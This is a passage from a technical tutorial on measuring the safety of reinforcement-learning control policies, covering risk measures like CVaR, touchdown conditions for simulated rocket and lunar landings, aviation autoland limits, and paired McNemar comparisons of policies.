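The sum's weakness also showed up when CGPO, an existing training method, limited summed cost. With a limit of 5, its policy hit obstacles in 4.12% of test flights but reached the target in only 10.3%. When the limit was 40, the policy reached the target in 97.7% of flights but hit an obstacle in 92.75%. Tan and colleagues point out that a limit on the total is hard to choose because it doesn't correspond to any particular clearance.

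### Combining many runs

Once each run has a number, the tester must choose how to summarize the runs. Policies A and B from the previous section show how much this choice matters. A good landing scores 260 under A and 235 under B, and a crash scores −100 under either.

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 249.2 | 234.7 | A |
| Failure fraction | 3% | 0.1% | B |
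| 5% quantile of return | 260 | 235 | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% of returns | 44 | 228.3 | B |
| Worst return | −100 | −100 | tie |

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, criticize training methods that limit only the average summed cost because, as the previous section showed, an average can hide rare crashes. In the last fifth of training on a robot navigation task, one such method, CPO, kept within the cost limit in only 25.8% of episodes, compared with 98.7% for their own method. CPO's violations during training were frequent and sustained, so it may have been exceeding its limit on the average as well.

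Chemingui and colleagues also report the mean return of the episodes that stayed within the limit, which was 19.21 for CPO and 9.77 for their method. CPO's mean is much higher, but only about a quarter of its episodes stayed within the limit.

The failure fraction doesn't measure how bad each failure was. One step in the *SteinGate* method also leaves out severity by capping each episode's cost at the limit, so a slight overrun counts the same as an enormous one. This is sensible if any overrun is a catastrophe, but it loses information if some overruns are harmless.

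The 5% quantile of return, called value at risk in finance, is the value that only the worst 5% of runs fall below. It does not depend on how bad those runs are. Policy A crashes in 3% of runs, so all its crashes fall below the 5% quantile, and A looks better than B by this measure.

Tan and colleagues' drone results are a real example of this. The CGPO policy with a limit of 5 hit obstacles in 4.12% of flights, and their own policy did so in 0.44%. But CGPO was safer as measured by the 5% quantile of each policy's smallest clearance over 10,240 test flights, which was 4.2 cm for CGPO and 1.8 cm for their policy. Both collision rates are below 5%, so the quantile left out every collision.

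Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst α share of runs. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it for the return G as the average of all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β(G) dβ

Here q_β(G) is the β quantile of the return. For policy A with α = 5%, the worst 5 episodes in 100 are on average 3 crashes and 2 good landings, so the CVaR is (3 × (−100) + 2 × 260)/5 = 44. For a quantity such as exceedance, where high values are bad, the tester averages the highest fraction α of values instead.

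B has the higher CVaR for any α between 0.1% and about 42%. Above that, A's is higher because its good landings outweigh its crashes again. CVaR also may not distinguish many mild failures from a few severe ones. Suppose one policy exceeds a limit by 1 unit in 10% of runs and another exceeds it by 10 units in 1% of runs. Their CVaRs are equal at α = 10%, but at α = 1% they are 1 and 10.

The worst case helps an engineer choose a safety margin. Tan and colleagues flew their policy 100 times in a second, more detailed simulator. The deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 1.9 cm per flight and reached 9.7 cm in the worst flight, so a margin based on the average would have been too small for that flight. They suggest making the obstacles slightly larger during training to allow for such errors. However, the worst observed case doesn't show how common such cases are, and it tends to get worse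 as the tester adds runs. A later section covers how many runs each kind of claim needs.

### Risk in the return and physical danger

Luo and Delage altered Lunar Lander to show clearly whether a policy avoids risk. Only landings to the right of the middle of the landing pad receive an extra random reward, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The expected return is the same on both sides, so training only for expected return favors neither.

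CVaR separates the two sides. Suppose every landing would score 200 without the random rewards. On the left, the worst 20% of landings average 200. On the right, the worst 20% of the random rewards average about −140, so the worst 20% of landings average about 60. A policy that maximises CVaR at α = 20% should therefore always land on the left.

Learning to do this was harder. The basic training method for CVaR learns only from the worst runs, which were 4 out of every 20 in these experiments. Luo and Delage added a term based on quantiles that lets the policy learn from all 20. Only their method produced policies that nearly always landed on the left, and it also reached the highest CVaR. Another method, Return Capping, had almost as high a mean return but landed on the left less consistently, so the mean return barely reflected the difference in risk.

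None of this made the landings physically safer, because the random reward affects only the score and the craft is no more likely to crash on the right than on the left. CVaR could even favour a more dangerous policy. If a policy always aims for the left but crashes in 2% of episodes, scoring −100 for each crash, its CVaR is (2 × (−100) + 18 × 200)/20 = 170. A policy that always lands safely on the right has a CVaR of about 60.

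For policies A and B, the CVaR of the return reflected physical danger because the lowest returns all came from crashes. If the reward leaves out a hazard or has large swings unrelated to safety, the tester should compute CVaR from a physical quantity such as peak exceedance or smallest clearance.

### Effectiveness and safety in simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these measures to policies that treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used intensive-care records to build a separate simulator for each patient. Over 96 simulated hours, a policy repeatedly set the patient's oxygen, fluids and dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

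Wang and colleagues measured effectiveness with a version of the SOFA score, which adds up signs of organ failure, so lower is better. For safety, they used lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate poor circulation, with a limit of 4 mmol/L. For each policy, they reported the percentage of time below the limit, the hours at or above it (the same information in different units), the peak lactate, and the integral of lactate above the limit.

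They compared 30 combinations of training algorithm, treatment timing and degree of personalisation on 70 patients. The table shows four policies that they trained on the simulator of the patient to be treated. SAC and TRPO, like PPO, are standard learning algorithms. The "constrained" versions add a penalty for unsafe states and adjust the penalty's weight during training. Some policies treated at fixed intervals, while others chose when to treat next.

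| Policy | Mean SOFA | Time below limit | Hours at or above limit | Mean peak lactate | Mean integral of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, chosen timing | 5.39 | 90.34% | 9.26 | 2.89 | 17.26 |
| Constrained PPO, fixed timing | 5.74 | 97.72% | 2.15 | 2.72 | 3.50 |
| Constrained TRPO, chosen timing | 6.20 | 95.99% | 3.84 | 2.54 | 4.02 |
| Constrained TRPO, fixed timing | 6.41 | 97.46% | 2.41 | 2.66 | 4.42 |

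SAC with chosen timing had the best SOFA score of all 30 policies, but its patients spent more than four times as long at or above the lactate limit as those under constrained PPO with fixed timing. The safety ranking also depended on the measure used. Constrained PPO had the shortest violations and the smallest integral, while constrained TRPO with chosen timing had the lowest peak. Of the two TRPO policies, the one with fixed timing had shorter violations but a higher peak and a larger integral.

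Effectiveness and safety didn't always trade off against each other. A constrained TRPO policy trained for the whole patient population, with fixed timing, did worse on both than all four policies in the table. It had a SOFA score of 7.96 and kept lactate below the limit only 89.15% of the time.

Every mean in the peak column is below the limit of 4, even though some patients crossed it. Most patients stayed below the limit throughout, and a few who started with high lactate accounted for most of the excess. For SAC with chosen timing, the integral of excess had a mean of 17.26 and a standard deviation of 72.36. The share of patients who crossed the limit, or the CVaR of the peak, would have described those few patients better.

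Safety measures also depend on how often the tester checks the state. Policies that chose when to make decisions could wait up to 36 hours between them, and lactate could rise and fall again in that time. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the safety measures on a regular time grid. The training penalty counted only the states at decision times, so a constrained policy could let lactate rise between decisions without being penalized.

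The small gaps between the constrained policies may be due to chance, since there were only 70 patients and one training run per policy. The simulators may also misrepresent real treatment, because hospital records don't show how patients would have responded to treatments they didn't receive.

In a second set of tests, on patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the target range was 65 to 80 mmHg, but all time at or above 65 mmHg counted as safe. A policy could therefore improve its safety figure by pushing blood pressure too high. Under one policy, patients' mean pressure was 81 mmHg, above the target range.

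## What counts as a safe landing

Each measure in the previous section tracks one quantity, such as a drone's clearance. Whether a landing is safe depends on several quantities, because a craft that touches down gently can still miss the pad or tip over. A safe-landing rule therefore sets a limit on each quantity at touchdown, and a landing counts as safe only if it meets every limit.

The simple Lunar Lander rule from the first section has no such limits, so it would accept a craft that drops hard onto its legs on the rough ground beside the pad.

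### The conditions at touchdown

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) use six conditions to define a safe landing for a simulated two-dimensional lander. The last column gives the usual reason for each kind of limit.

| Quantity at touchdown | Limit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target position | at most 0.20 | Missing the prepared ground |
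| Vertical speed | at most 0.15 | Breaking the legs |
| Horizontal speed, relative to its target value | at most 0.15 | Tripping over a leg |
| Tilt | at most 0.10 | Toppling |
| Left leg's contact signal | at least 0.50 | Standing on one leg |
| Right leg's contact signal | at least 0.50 | Standing on one leg |

Such numbers are hard to interpret without their units. If these limits were applied to Lunar Lander's readings, the two speed limits would look equal but would allow 1.125 units per second vertically and only 0.75 horizontally, because the readings use different scales. The tilt limit would be 0.10 radians, or about 6 degrees. The contact signals are either 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.50 would mean that the leg is touching the ground.

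The tester also has to decide when to take each reading. The two legs rarely touch the ground at the same instant, so it makes sense to record the speeds just before the first contact and check the legs shortly afterwards. If the tester reads the speed after the legs have absorbed the impact, even a very hard landing will pass.

The same readings give a robustness value for the landing. Suppose a craft lands 0.10 from the target with a vertical speed of 0.12, a horizontal speed of 0.05 and a tilt of 0.02. As fractions of their limits, the margins are 0.50, 0.20, 0.67 and 0.80, so vertical speed came closest to breaking the rule.

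### Why separate success rates are not enough

A test report might list how often a policy meets each condition. This doesn't settle how often it lands safely, because all the conditions have to hold in the same episode. If εᵢ is the chance of breaking condition i, then

1 − Σ εᵢ ≤ Pr(all conditions hold) ≤ 1 − max εᵢ

Suppose a safe landing requires all of six conditions, and each holds in 99% of episodes. The policy lands safely 99% of the time if the failures always happen together, about 94.1% (0.99⁶) if they are independent, and 94% if no two ever happen in the same episode. The same six success rates are therefore consistent with a failure probability anywhere from 1% to 6%.

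A large rocket-landing test shows how much failures can overlap. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, trained a policy with PPO to land a simulated rocket that starts 1,000 to 1,500 units to the side of its pad. The simulator includes wind, gusts, sensor noise, delayed commands and variations in engine thrust. They counted a landing as successful if it met three conditions:

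- The rocket was within 16 units of the pad's centre.
- It was descending at no more than 0.2 units per frame, with 60 frames per second.
- Its horizontal speed was no more than 0.25 units per frame.

In 100,000 episodes, the policy landed successfully 96,656 times, touched down unsuccessfully 3,237 times and ran out of time 107 times. Of the unsuccessful touchdowns, 3,179 missed the pad, 491 were too fast vertically and 452 were too fast horizontally. These counts add up to more than 3,237 because many touchdowns broke more than one limit. If the three kinds of failure had been independent, about 4.1% of touchdowns would have failed, but only 3.2% did. Most of the touchdowns that were too fast also missed the pad, and only 58 of the unsuccessful touchdowns were on it.

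### A rule that leaves out tilt

None of the three conditions limits how far the rocket may lean. Among the 96,656 accepted landings, the average tilt was 4.9 degrees, but the largest was 50.71 degrees. A rocket leaning that far would probably fall over, but the simulator can't show this because each episode ends at touchdown.

Chowdhury and Joshi suggest 10 degrees as a stricter limit on tilt but don't estimate the success rate under it. The 95th percentile of tilt among accepted landings was 10.149 degrees, so at least 5% of them, or 4,833 landings, were beyond 10 degrees. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate from 96.7% to at most about 91.8%, without any change in how the rocket flies. The true figure is probably close to that bound, because 10 degrees is only just below the 95th percentile.

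The rocket has a good reason to tilt in flight, since it has to lean to accelerate towards the pad and lean the other way to brake. Chowdhury and Joshi therefore removed the tilt penalty that applied throughout the flight in the final stage of training. They kept a small tilt term in the reward for landing:

landing bonus = 40 + 10 × softness + 5 × (1 − tilt/10°)

Softness runs from 0 at the vertical speed limit to 1 for a touchdown with no vertical speed. A perfectly upright landing earns 45 to 55 points, and one at 50.71 degrees earns about 20 to 30. A failed touchdown loses at least 15. Landing upright therefore increased the policy's reward somewhat, but meeting the three conditions at any angle increased it much more.

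Chowdhury and Joshi warn that their success rate is not the rate of upright landings. A reader who saw only the headline figure could not know this.

### Statistics from successful landings only

Studies often report landing quality for successful landings only. This makes the policy look better than it is, because the success rule has already excluded the worst cases. In the rocket test with wind, accepted landings missed by 6.9 units on average, and the 95th percentile was 13.1. Neither figure could have exceeded 16, the largest miss the rule accepts, however badly the policy missed in its other episodes.

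Averaging distance over successful landings only can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose policies C and D each land 5 units from the centre in 90 of 100 attempts. In the other 10, C lands 40 units from the centre, outside the limit, while D lands 15 units from it, just inside. Among successful landings, C's average distance is 5 units and D's is 6, so C looks more accurate. Over all attempts, C's average is 8.5 units and D's is still 6.

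Fuel use can be just as misleading when it is reported only for successful landings. The rocket started with 1,000 units of fuel and emptied its tank in 263 episodes, all of which ended in a failed touchdown or a timeout. The successful landings don't show this, since 95% of them used less than about 227 units. A tester should report touchdown speeds and distances for every episode that reached the ground, and fuel use for every episode.

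### Two policies with unclear starting conditions

In *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) also tested a similar policy without wind or sensor noise. They used a stricter rule that limited tilt to 10 degrees and vertical speed to 0.15 units per frame. The policy met all four conditions in 99,980 of 100,000 episodes. The other 20 landings missed the pad but met the limits on speed and tilt.

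Even over all 100,000 episodes, the touchdown averages in this test would have been a poor guide to the failures. The average vertical speed was about 3.2 standard deviations below its limit, and the average miss distance was about 4.5 below. If both were normally distributed, roughly 80 landings would have been too fast and probably none would have missed the pad. In fact, none were too fast and 20 missed, so the tester has to count the failures directly.

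Chowdhury and Joshi compare the policy's 99.98% success rate with 68.31% for an older policy that they had helped develop. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because they give conflicting accounts of where the older policy started. They describe testing both policies on the same episodes, which start 1,000 to 1,500 units from the pad, and partly blame the older policy's failures on its inability to cross that distance. Elsewhere they say the older policy started almost directly above the pad, and emphasise that the new policy did better despite a much harder task.

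If the older policy started near the pad, it had an easier task than the new policy. Its lower score would still favour the new policy, but wouldn't show how large the gap would be if both started from the same place. If the older policy started far away, it had to make a journey it wasn't trained for, so the test is weak evidence of how well it lands.

The two policies also can't have faced the same vertical speed limit, if the published figures are correct. The older policy touched down at an average of 0.190 units per frame, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the share of values that can lie at least a distance d below the average:

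share ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²) = 0.045² / (0.045² + 0.040²) ≈ 56%

At most 56% of its touchdowns can therefore have met the limit of 0.15, yet 68.31% were counted as successes. If the 0.190 is an average over successful landings only, the conflict is clearer, because that average is above the limit.

Under the four-condition rule, the older policy would have scored even lower. The new policy is very likely better, but 31.67 percentage points does not reliably measure the improvement.

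### Return cut-offs and coming to rest

Some researchers judge landings by the return alone. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019), Zhang, Balkcom and Li used the continuous-throttle version of Lunar Lander and counted a return below 0 as a crash, a return above 200 as a successful landing, and a return in between as a landing outside the desired area.

These cut-offs are convenient because every simulator reports the return, but they can misclassify episodes. Suppose a lander crashes upright in the middle of the pad with a combined speed reading of 0.3. Its shaping score has risen by 111 points, from about −141 at the start to −30. Subtracting 100 for the crash and 30 for fuel leaves a return of −19, which correctly counts as a crash. If both legs touch the ground just before the body does, the return is 20 points higher, at +1, and the crash counts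 as a landing.

The cut-off can also misclassify landings with returns near 200. A gentle landing in the middle of the pad returns about 230, but if the craft hovers first and burns another 35 points' worth of fuel, the return drops to about 195, below the cut-off. A hard landing can still return more than 200, as an earlier section explained.

Coming to rest is a better test, because it depends on what physically happened. For example, it would exclude a rocket that touched down and then kept sliding. But it still doesn't account for the force of the impact.

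*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* uses this test for Lunar Lander and also reports the median descent speed when the craft first touches the ground. It compares PPO with PPL, a method that trains a policy to follow recommended speeds instead of maximizing a reward.

| Method and conditions | Success rate | Median descent speed at first contact |
|---|---|---|
| PPL, no wind | 100.0% | 0.65 m/s |
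| PPO, no wind | 98.8% | 0.98 m/s |
| PPL, wind | 84.6% | 0.74 m/s |
| PPO, wind | 81.2% | 0.56 m/s |

Without wind, the success rates are almost the same, but PPO's typical touchdown is about 50% faster. The legs must therefore absorb more than twice as much energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. If the limit were 0.8 m/s, the recommended touchdown speed for PPL, at least half of PPO's touchdowns without wind would fail. With wind, PPO had the gentler typical touchdown but succeeded slightly less often.

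### What touchdown limits leave out

Even a good touchdown rule covers only the last moment of the flight. A craft can skim a ridge on the way down and then land perfectly. The tester needs separate limits for the approach, such as a minimum clearance or a maximum time outside a permitted corridor.

Planetary landing studies often include a glide-slope constraint, which keeps the craft inside a cone above its target. Iiyama, Tomita and colleagues (2021) say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Landing Site Selection* that the constraint is useful because it makes the craft less likely to hit terrain at low altitude and helps its sensors keep a good view of the landing site.

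Aviation authorities also check the approach separately from the landing. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), sets conditions for each. During the approach, for example, the aircraft must hold its speed within set limits from 500 feet until it begins to raise its nose for touchdown. It must also stay close to its intended path from 300 feet down to the height at which the pilot decides whether to land.

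Remaining fuel matters because the landing site may turn out to be unsafe. Iiyama and colleagues describe a lander choosing between two possible sites. With little fuel left, the safest choice may be to fly directly to the nearer one, but with more fuel, a longer route may be safer if it lets the lander divert to the other site after a closer look. Under a touchdown rule, a craft that lands with half its fuel counts the same as one that lands with none left, even though only the first could have diverted.

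The ground can make a gentle, upright touchdown unsafe. Iiyama and colleagues assessed simulated lunar terrain with a method from a NASA hazard-avoidance project. For each possible landing point, the method calculates the steepest slope the lander could rest on, considering every direction its feet might face. It rejects the point if that slope is too steep or the ground is too rough. Their policy could change its target during the descent. It landed successfully in 94.8% of episodes on terrain where more than 80% of the area around the first target was hazardous.

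Engine exhaust is also a hazard because it can dig into loose soil, hide the ground behind dust and throw debris at nearby equipment. The craft's position, speed and tilt at touchdown don't measure these effects.

### How aviation sets the limits

Regulators of automatic aircraft landing set two things: the limits at touchdown and how often a system may exceed them. In Europe, these requirements are part of EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The touchdown limits are in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), which gives these acceptable probabilities for a standard runway 45 m wide:

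| Touchdown outcome | All conditions vary as expected | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 823 m past the start | 1 in 1 million | not applicable |
| More than 914 m past the start | not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
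| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

A manufacturer can meet the structural requirement by showing that the descent rate and sideways load stay within their limits. The descent rate limit is the higher of 10 feet (about 3 m) per second and the limit used to certify the aircraft's structure.

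The second column of probabilities prevents good results in easy conditions from hiding poor results in hard ones. The manufacturer holds one variable, such as the aircraft's weight, at its worst value while the others vary normally. For wind, EASA adjusts the acceptable probability according to how often the worst winds occur.

In the rocket test with wind, Chowdhury and Joshi report an overall failure rate of 3.3%, but the rate varied with the weather. It was 1.2% in calm episodes, 11.9% in the most severe fifth of the weather scale, and 31.9% in the strongest winds. Other disturbances also grew with the severity of the weather, so the wind may not account for the whole increase.

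EASA sets a separate probability for each outcome, but adding them gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding any limit. Under normally varying conditions, the total is 4.1 per million landings. The simulated rockets failed far more often:

| System and rule | Failures per million landings |
|---|---|
| Aircraft, all EASA limits | at most 4.1 |
| Rocket without wind, four conditions | 200 |
| Rocket with wind, three conditions | 33,440 |
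| Rocket with wind, 10-degree tilt limit added | at least about 81,800 |

The best rocket result is therefore about 50 times the aircraft limit, and the result with wind is about 8,000 times the limit even without a tilt condition. These ratios compare the acceptable failure rates and don't account for how hard the landings are. An aircraft has more than 750 m of runway to touch down on, while the rocket must land within 16 units of a point. The rocket figures also depend on a simplified simulator whose disturbances Chowdhury and Joshi did not match to any real vehicle.

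An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its simulator is realistic. EASA requires analysis, for example by simulation, and flight tests to validate it, typically about 100 landings. That is far too few to measure a rate of one in a million, so their purpose is to check the simulator. The analysis also has to cover the ground before the runway, because a system that measures height by radio can misjudge the aircraft's height over uneven terrain. EASA's examples include a hilltop runway and one that begins just beyond a 6 m sea wall.

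In the United States, the corresponding guidance was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *AC 120-28D* (1999). Two newer circulars replace it, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. Manufacturers may also use equivalent EASA criteria where the two agencies have agreed on them.

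## Comparing two policies from the same starting conditions

The two rocket-landing policies in the previous section were hard to compare because they may have started from different states. In a paired comparison, the tester avoids this problem by running both policies from the same starting states, with the same disturbances, and comparing the outcomes case by case.

### Running a paired comparison

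1. Draw a set of starting states from the operating conditions, and give each one a random seed, the number from which the simulator generates gusts, sensor noise and other random events.
2. Run both policies from every starting state, using the same seed for both.
3. Apply the same safety rule to both trajectories.
4. Count the pairs in which both policies were safe, both failed, only the first failed, or only the second failed.

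Suppose an engineer tests an old landing policy and a new one from the same 1,000 starting conditions. The old policy fails from 30 of them and the new one from 12, including 10 from which both fail.

| | New policy safe | New policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy safe | 968 | 2 |
| Old policy failed | 20 | 10 |

In 978 of the pairs, the two policies had the same outcome. As *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) explains, such cases add nothing to the measured difference, because neither policy did better. The evidence is in the other 22 pairs, where only one policy failed. If the policies were equally safe, each of these failures would be equally likely to belong to either policy, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs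 data*, give the formula, which for this example is:

z = (20 − 2) / √(20 + 2) ≈ 3.8

Two equally safe policies would produce a split this uneven about once in 8,000 tests. An engineer who ignored the pairing would compare 3% with 1.2% as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 episodes:

z = (0.030 − 0.012) / √(0.021 × 0.979 × 2/1,000) ≈ 2.8

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tests, so the same 2,000 runs now look like much weaker evidence.

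Pairing helps because some starts are hard for any policy. In separate tests, one policy may happen to draw more of the hard starts than the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the size of the benefit:

Var(paired difference) = Var(unpaired difference) − (2/n) × Cov

Here n is the number of pairs and Cov is the covariance of the two outcomes. In the example, the covariance is 0.010 − 0.030 × 0.012 ≈ 0.0096. This is how much more often both policies fail than they would if their failures were independent. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by 47%. Separate tests would need about 1,890 episodes per policy to be equally precise. The estimated improvement is 1.8 percentage points either way, but its 95% confidence interval is 0.9 to 2.7 points with pairing and 0.5 to 3.1 without.

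Pairing can also make the comparison less precise. If one policy tends to fail in wind from the left and the other in wind from the right, the covariance may be negative, and by Sharma's formula the paired test then has a larger variance than separate tests.

Two runs with the same seed can still have different disturbances. If one policy's actions make the simulator draw an extra random number, every later gust may differ between the two runs. A tester can prevent this by generating the wind and noise for each episode in advance. If the policies act partly at random, their choices need a separate source of random numbers.

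### Small tests and many policies

The formula for z is an approximation. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, which is about 0.00012 for 20 against 2. Fagerland and colleagues found this version too cautious, so it often misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives about 0.00007 here. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the intended limit of 5%.

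The choice between the exact and mid-p tests matters most in small samples. In one of their examples, a medical study of 21 children, seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039, so only the mid-p result was below the usual 0.05 threshold.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used the exact test to compare versions of a robot system on 100 shared episodes. The full system's success rate was 28 percentage points higher than the basic one's. Several individual additions had smaller effects with wide confidence intervals, which the paper treats only as supporting evidence.

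Comparing many policies also raises the chance of a false alarm. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen robot policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases. Fourteen policies form 91 pairs of policies, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average even if all the policies were equally good. The paper therefore applies a stricter standard, called the Holm correction, to these comparisons.

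### Equal failure rates on different starts

Suppose two policies each fail from 20 of 1,000 shared starts, but only one start makes both fail. Each policy then fails alone from 19 starts, so z is 0 and the test gives no evidence that either is safer overall. But the policies fail in almost entirely different situations. If one fails mostly in crosswinds and the other mostly with a heavy load, the better choice depends on the site and the cargo. An operator who could predict perfectly which policy would fail from each start could avoid all but one of the failures by choosing the policy for each start.

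Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, found a similar pattern in robot tasks, although they measured success and not safety. They used 510 simulated episodes to test an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which issued movement commands directly, and compared it with policies trained on robot demonstrations. The agent's overall success rate was almost the same as that of one such policy, Qwen-RobotManip:

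| Controller | All tasks | Tasks that need driving around | Tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 46.7% | 56.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 45.6% | 43.9% | 50.0% |

A paired comparison also gives no information about starting conditions that the tester didn't include. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) proves this with a simple system whose state is one number, x. At each step the next state is 1.1x plus the policy's action, and the run fails if x reaches 1 or −1. The good policy always chooses −0.6x, which halves x at every step. The bad policy does the same when x is between −0.5 and 0.5 but takes no action outside that range, so x grows by 10% per step and the run fails within eight steps.

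The two policies produce identical trajectories from any start between −0.5 and 0.5, so no measure could distinguish them from these starts. If the starts are spread evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the good policy always succeeds and the bad one fails about 47% of the time.

### Finding where behaviour parts

The four counts show which starts separate the policies, but an engineer who wants to fix a failure also needs to know which decision led to it. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS for this kind of comparison. It looks for disagreement states, in which the two policies choose different actions, and it needs a simulator that can save and restore its state:

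1. Run one policy, called the leader, and check at every step what the other policy would do in the same state.
2. When the actions differ, save the state, let the other policy take over for h steps, and record where it goes.
3. Restore the saved state and let the leader continue. Its next h steps form the other branch.
4. Repeat this at every disagreement state, over several episodes.
5. Score each pair of branches by how much their final states differ in value, and keep the pairs with the highest scores.
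6. Swap the policies' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states the search reaches.

The values in step 5 come from the policies' own estimates of future reward. Amitai and Amir rescale each policy's estimates to run from 0 to 1, because the two policies may use different scales, and then add them:

score = |V(leader's last state) − V(other policy's last state)|, where V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s)

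For example, if the policies value the end of one branch at 0.9 and 0.8 and the end of the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If one policy overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but the car ends up in the same place, the score is 0. Counting disagreements would give such harmless differences the same weight as serious ones.

Amitai and Amir tested whether clips selected by DISAGREEMENTS help people compare policies. In the first study, 74 people watched clips of policies playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and chose the better player from each of three pairs. Some saw DISAGREEMENTS clips, and others saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that picks important moments for each policy separately. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the strongest player hopping between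 logs, which some viewers took for indecision.

The second study asked 45 people which of two driving policies had more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. The results were mixed. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one comparison, but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one of the cars only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS did not make people significantly more confident in their answers or more satisfied with the clips in either study.

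The score depends on estimates of reward, so a branch that passes dangerously close to an obstacle may score low if the reward leaves out the danger. A tester could instead use the difference between the two branches' smallest safety margins. If one branch comes within 0.2 m of an obstacle and the other stays 1.5 m away, the score would be 1.3. The branches must also be long enough for the danger to appear. Amitai and Amir used 5 steps in Frogger and 10 on the highway, but a lander that starts braking too late may not crash until many steps later. Disagreements matter most in boundary states, where one wrong action makes failure certain. The next section explains how to find these states.

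Later work refined the idea:

- Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate differences in ability from differences in preference. A disagreement counts as a preference if both policies strongly favour their own action, value the current state about equally, and are about equally satisfied with where their own branch ends. In their driving example, a cautious policy might merge behind another car and a fast one in front of it. By this definition, a reckless policy that places a high value on a risky outcome can also count as having a different preference.
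- Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, count a state only if the different actions also lead to different next states. They let the user choose which outcomes to compare, so a tester could include a safety measure that is not part of the reward.
- Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people whether an update had improved a policy in a small grid game. People judged more accurately after watching both versions on the board where their scores differed most than after watching them on a random board or on the one where they had given feedback. An extreme case like this makes a difference easy to see, but it doesn't show how often the difference occurs.

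### Training a challenger

An engineer with only one policy can train a second one to compare it with. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Delta. Delta first searches for starting states that make the original policy fail, and records every run. It then trains the second policy on these records, without any new trials. It runs both policies from each of many starting states and flags every case in which the second policy has the higher return, however small the gap.

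He and colleagues tried Delta on five simulated tasks, searching for two hours at a time. Delta flagged an average of 2,518 cases per task. They then retrained the original policies on the challengers' better runs and repeated the search for failures.

| Task | Cases flagged | Distinct starting regions | Failures found before retraining | Failures found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 105.6 | 81.0 | 77.4 | 0 |
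| Car in a valley | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | 167.2 | 37.4 |
| Swinging pendulum | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | 1,183.6 | 265.0 |
| One-legged robot | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 154.4 | 106.2 |
| Two-legged robot | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 251.8 | 105.0 |

The number of flagged cases is a poor measure of how many separate faults a policy has. In the valley task, 3,752 cases came from about 58 small regions of starting states, and the policy's trajectories from those starts followed only three or four patterns.

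The reward determines what a flagged case means for safety. In cart-pole, a policy loses points only by failing, so the original policy failed in every flagged case, though the challenger may have failed later too. In the valley task, the policy loses a point per step, so Delta flags a car that reaches the top even one step later than the challenger's. The walking robots earn points for speed as well as for staying upright, so a challenger that runs fast and falls near the end could outscore a slower policy that never falls.

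If the reward leaves out a hazard, a test that scores by return can flag the safer policy instead of the unsafe one. In the Media Streaming task from an earlier section, the policies that let the buffer run empty in every episode lost almost no points, while the safer ones lost about 22. If one of the unsafe policies were the challenger, the test would flag the safer policy in nearly every episode.

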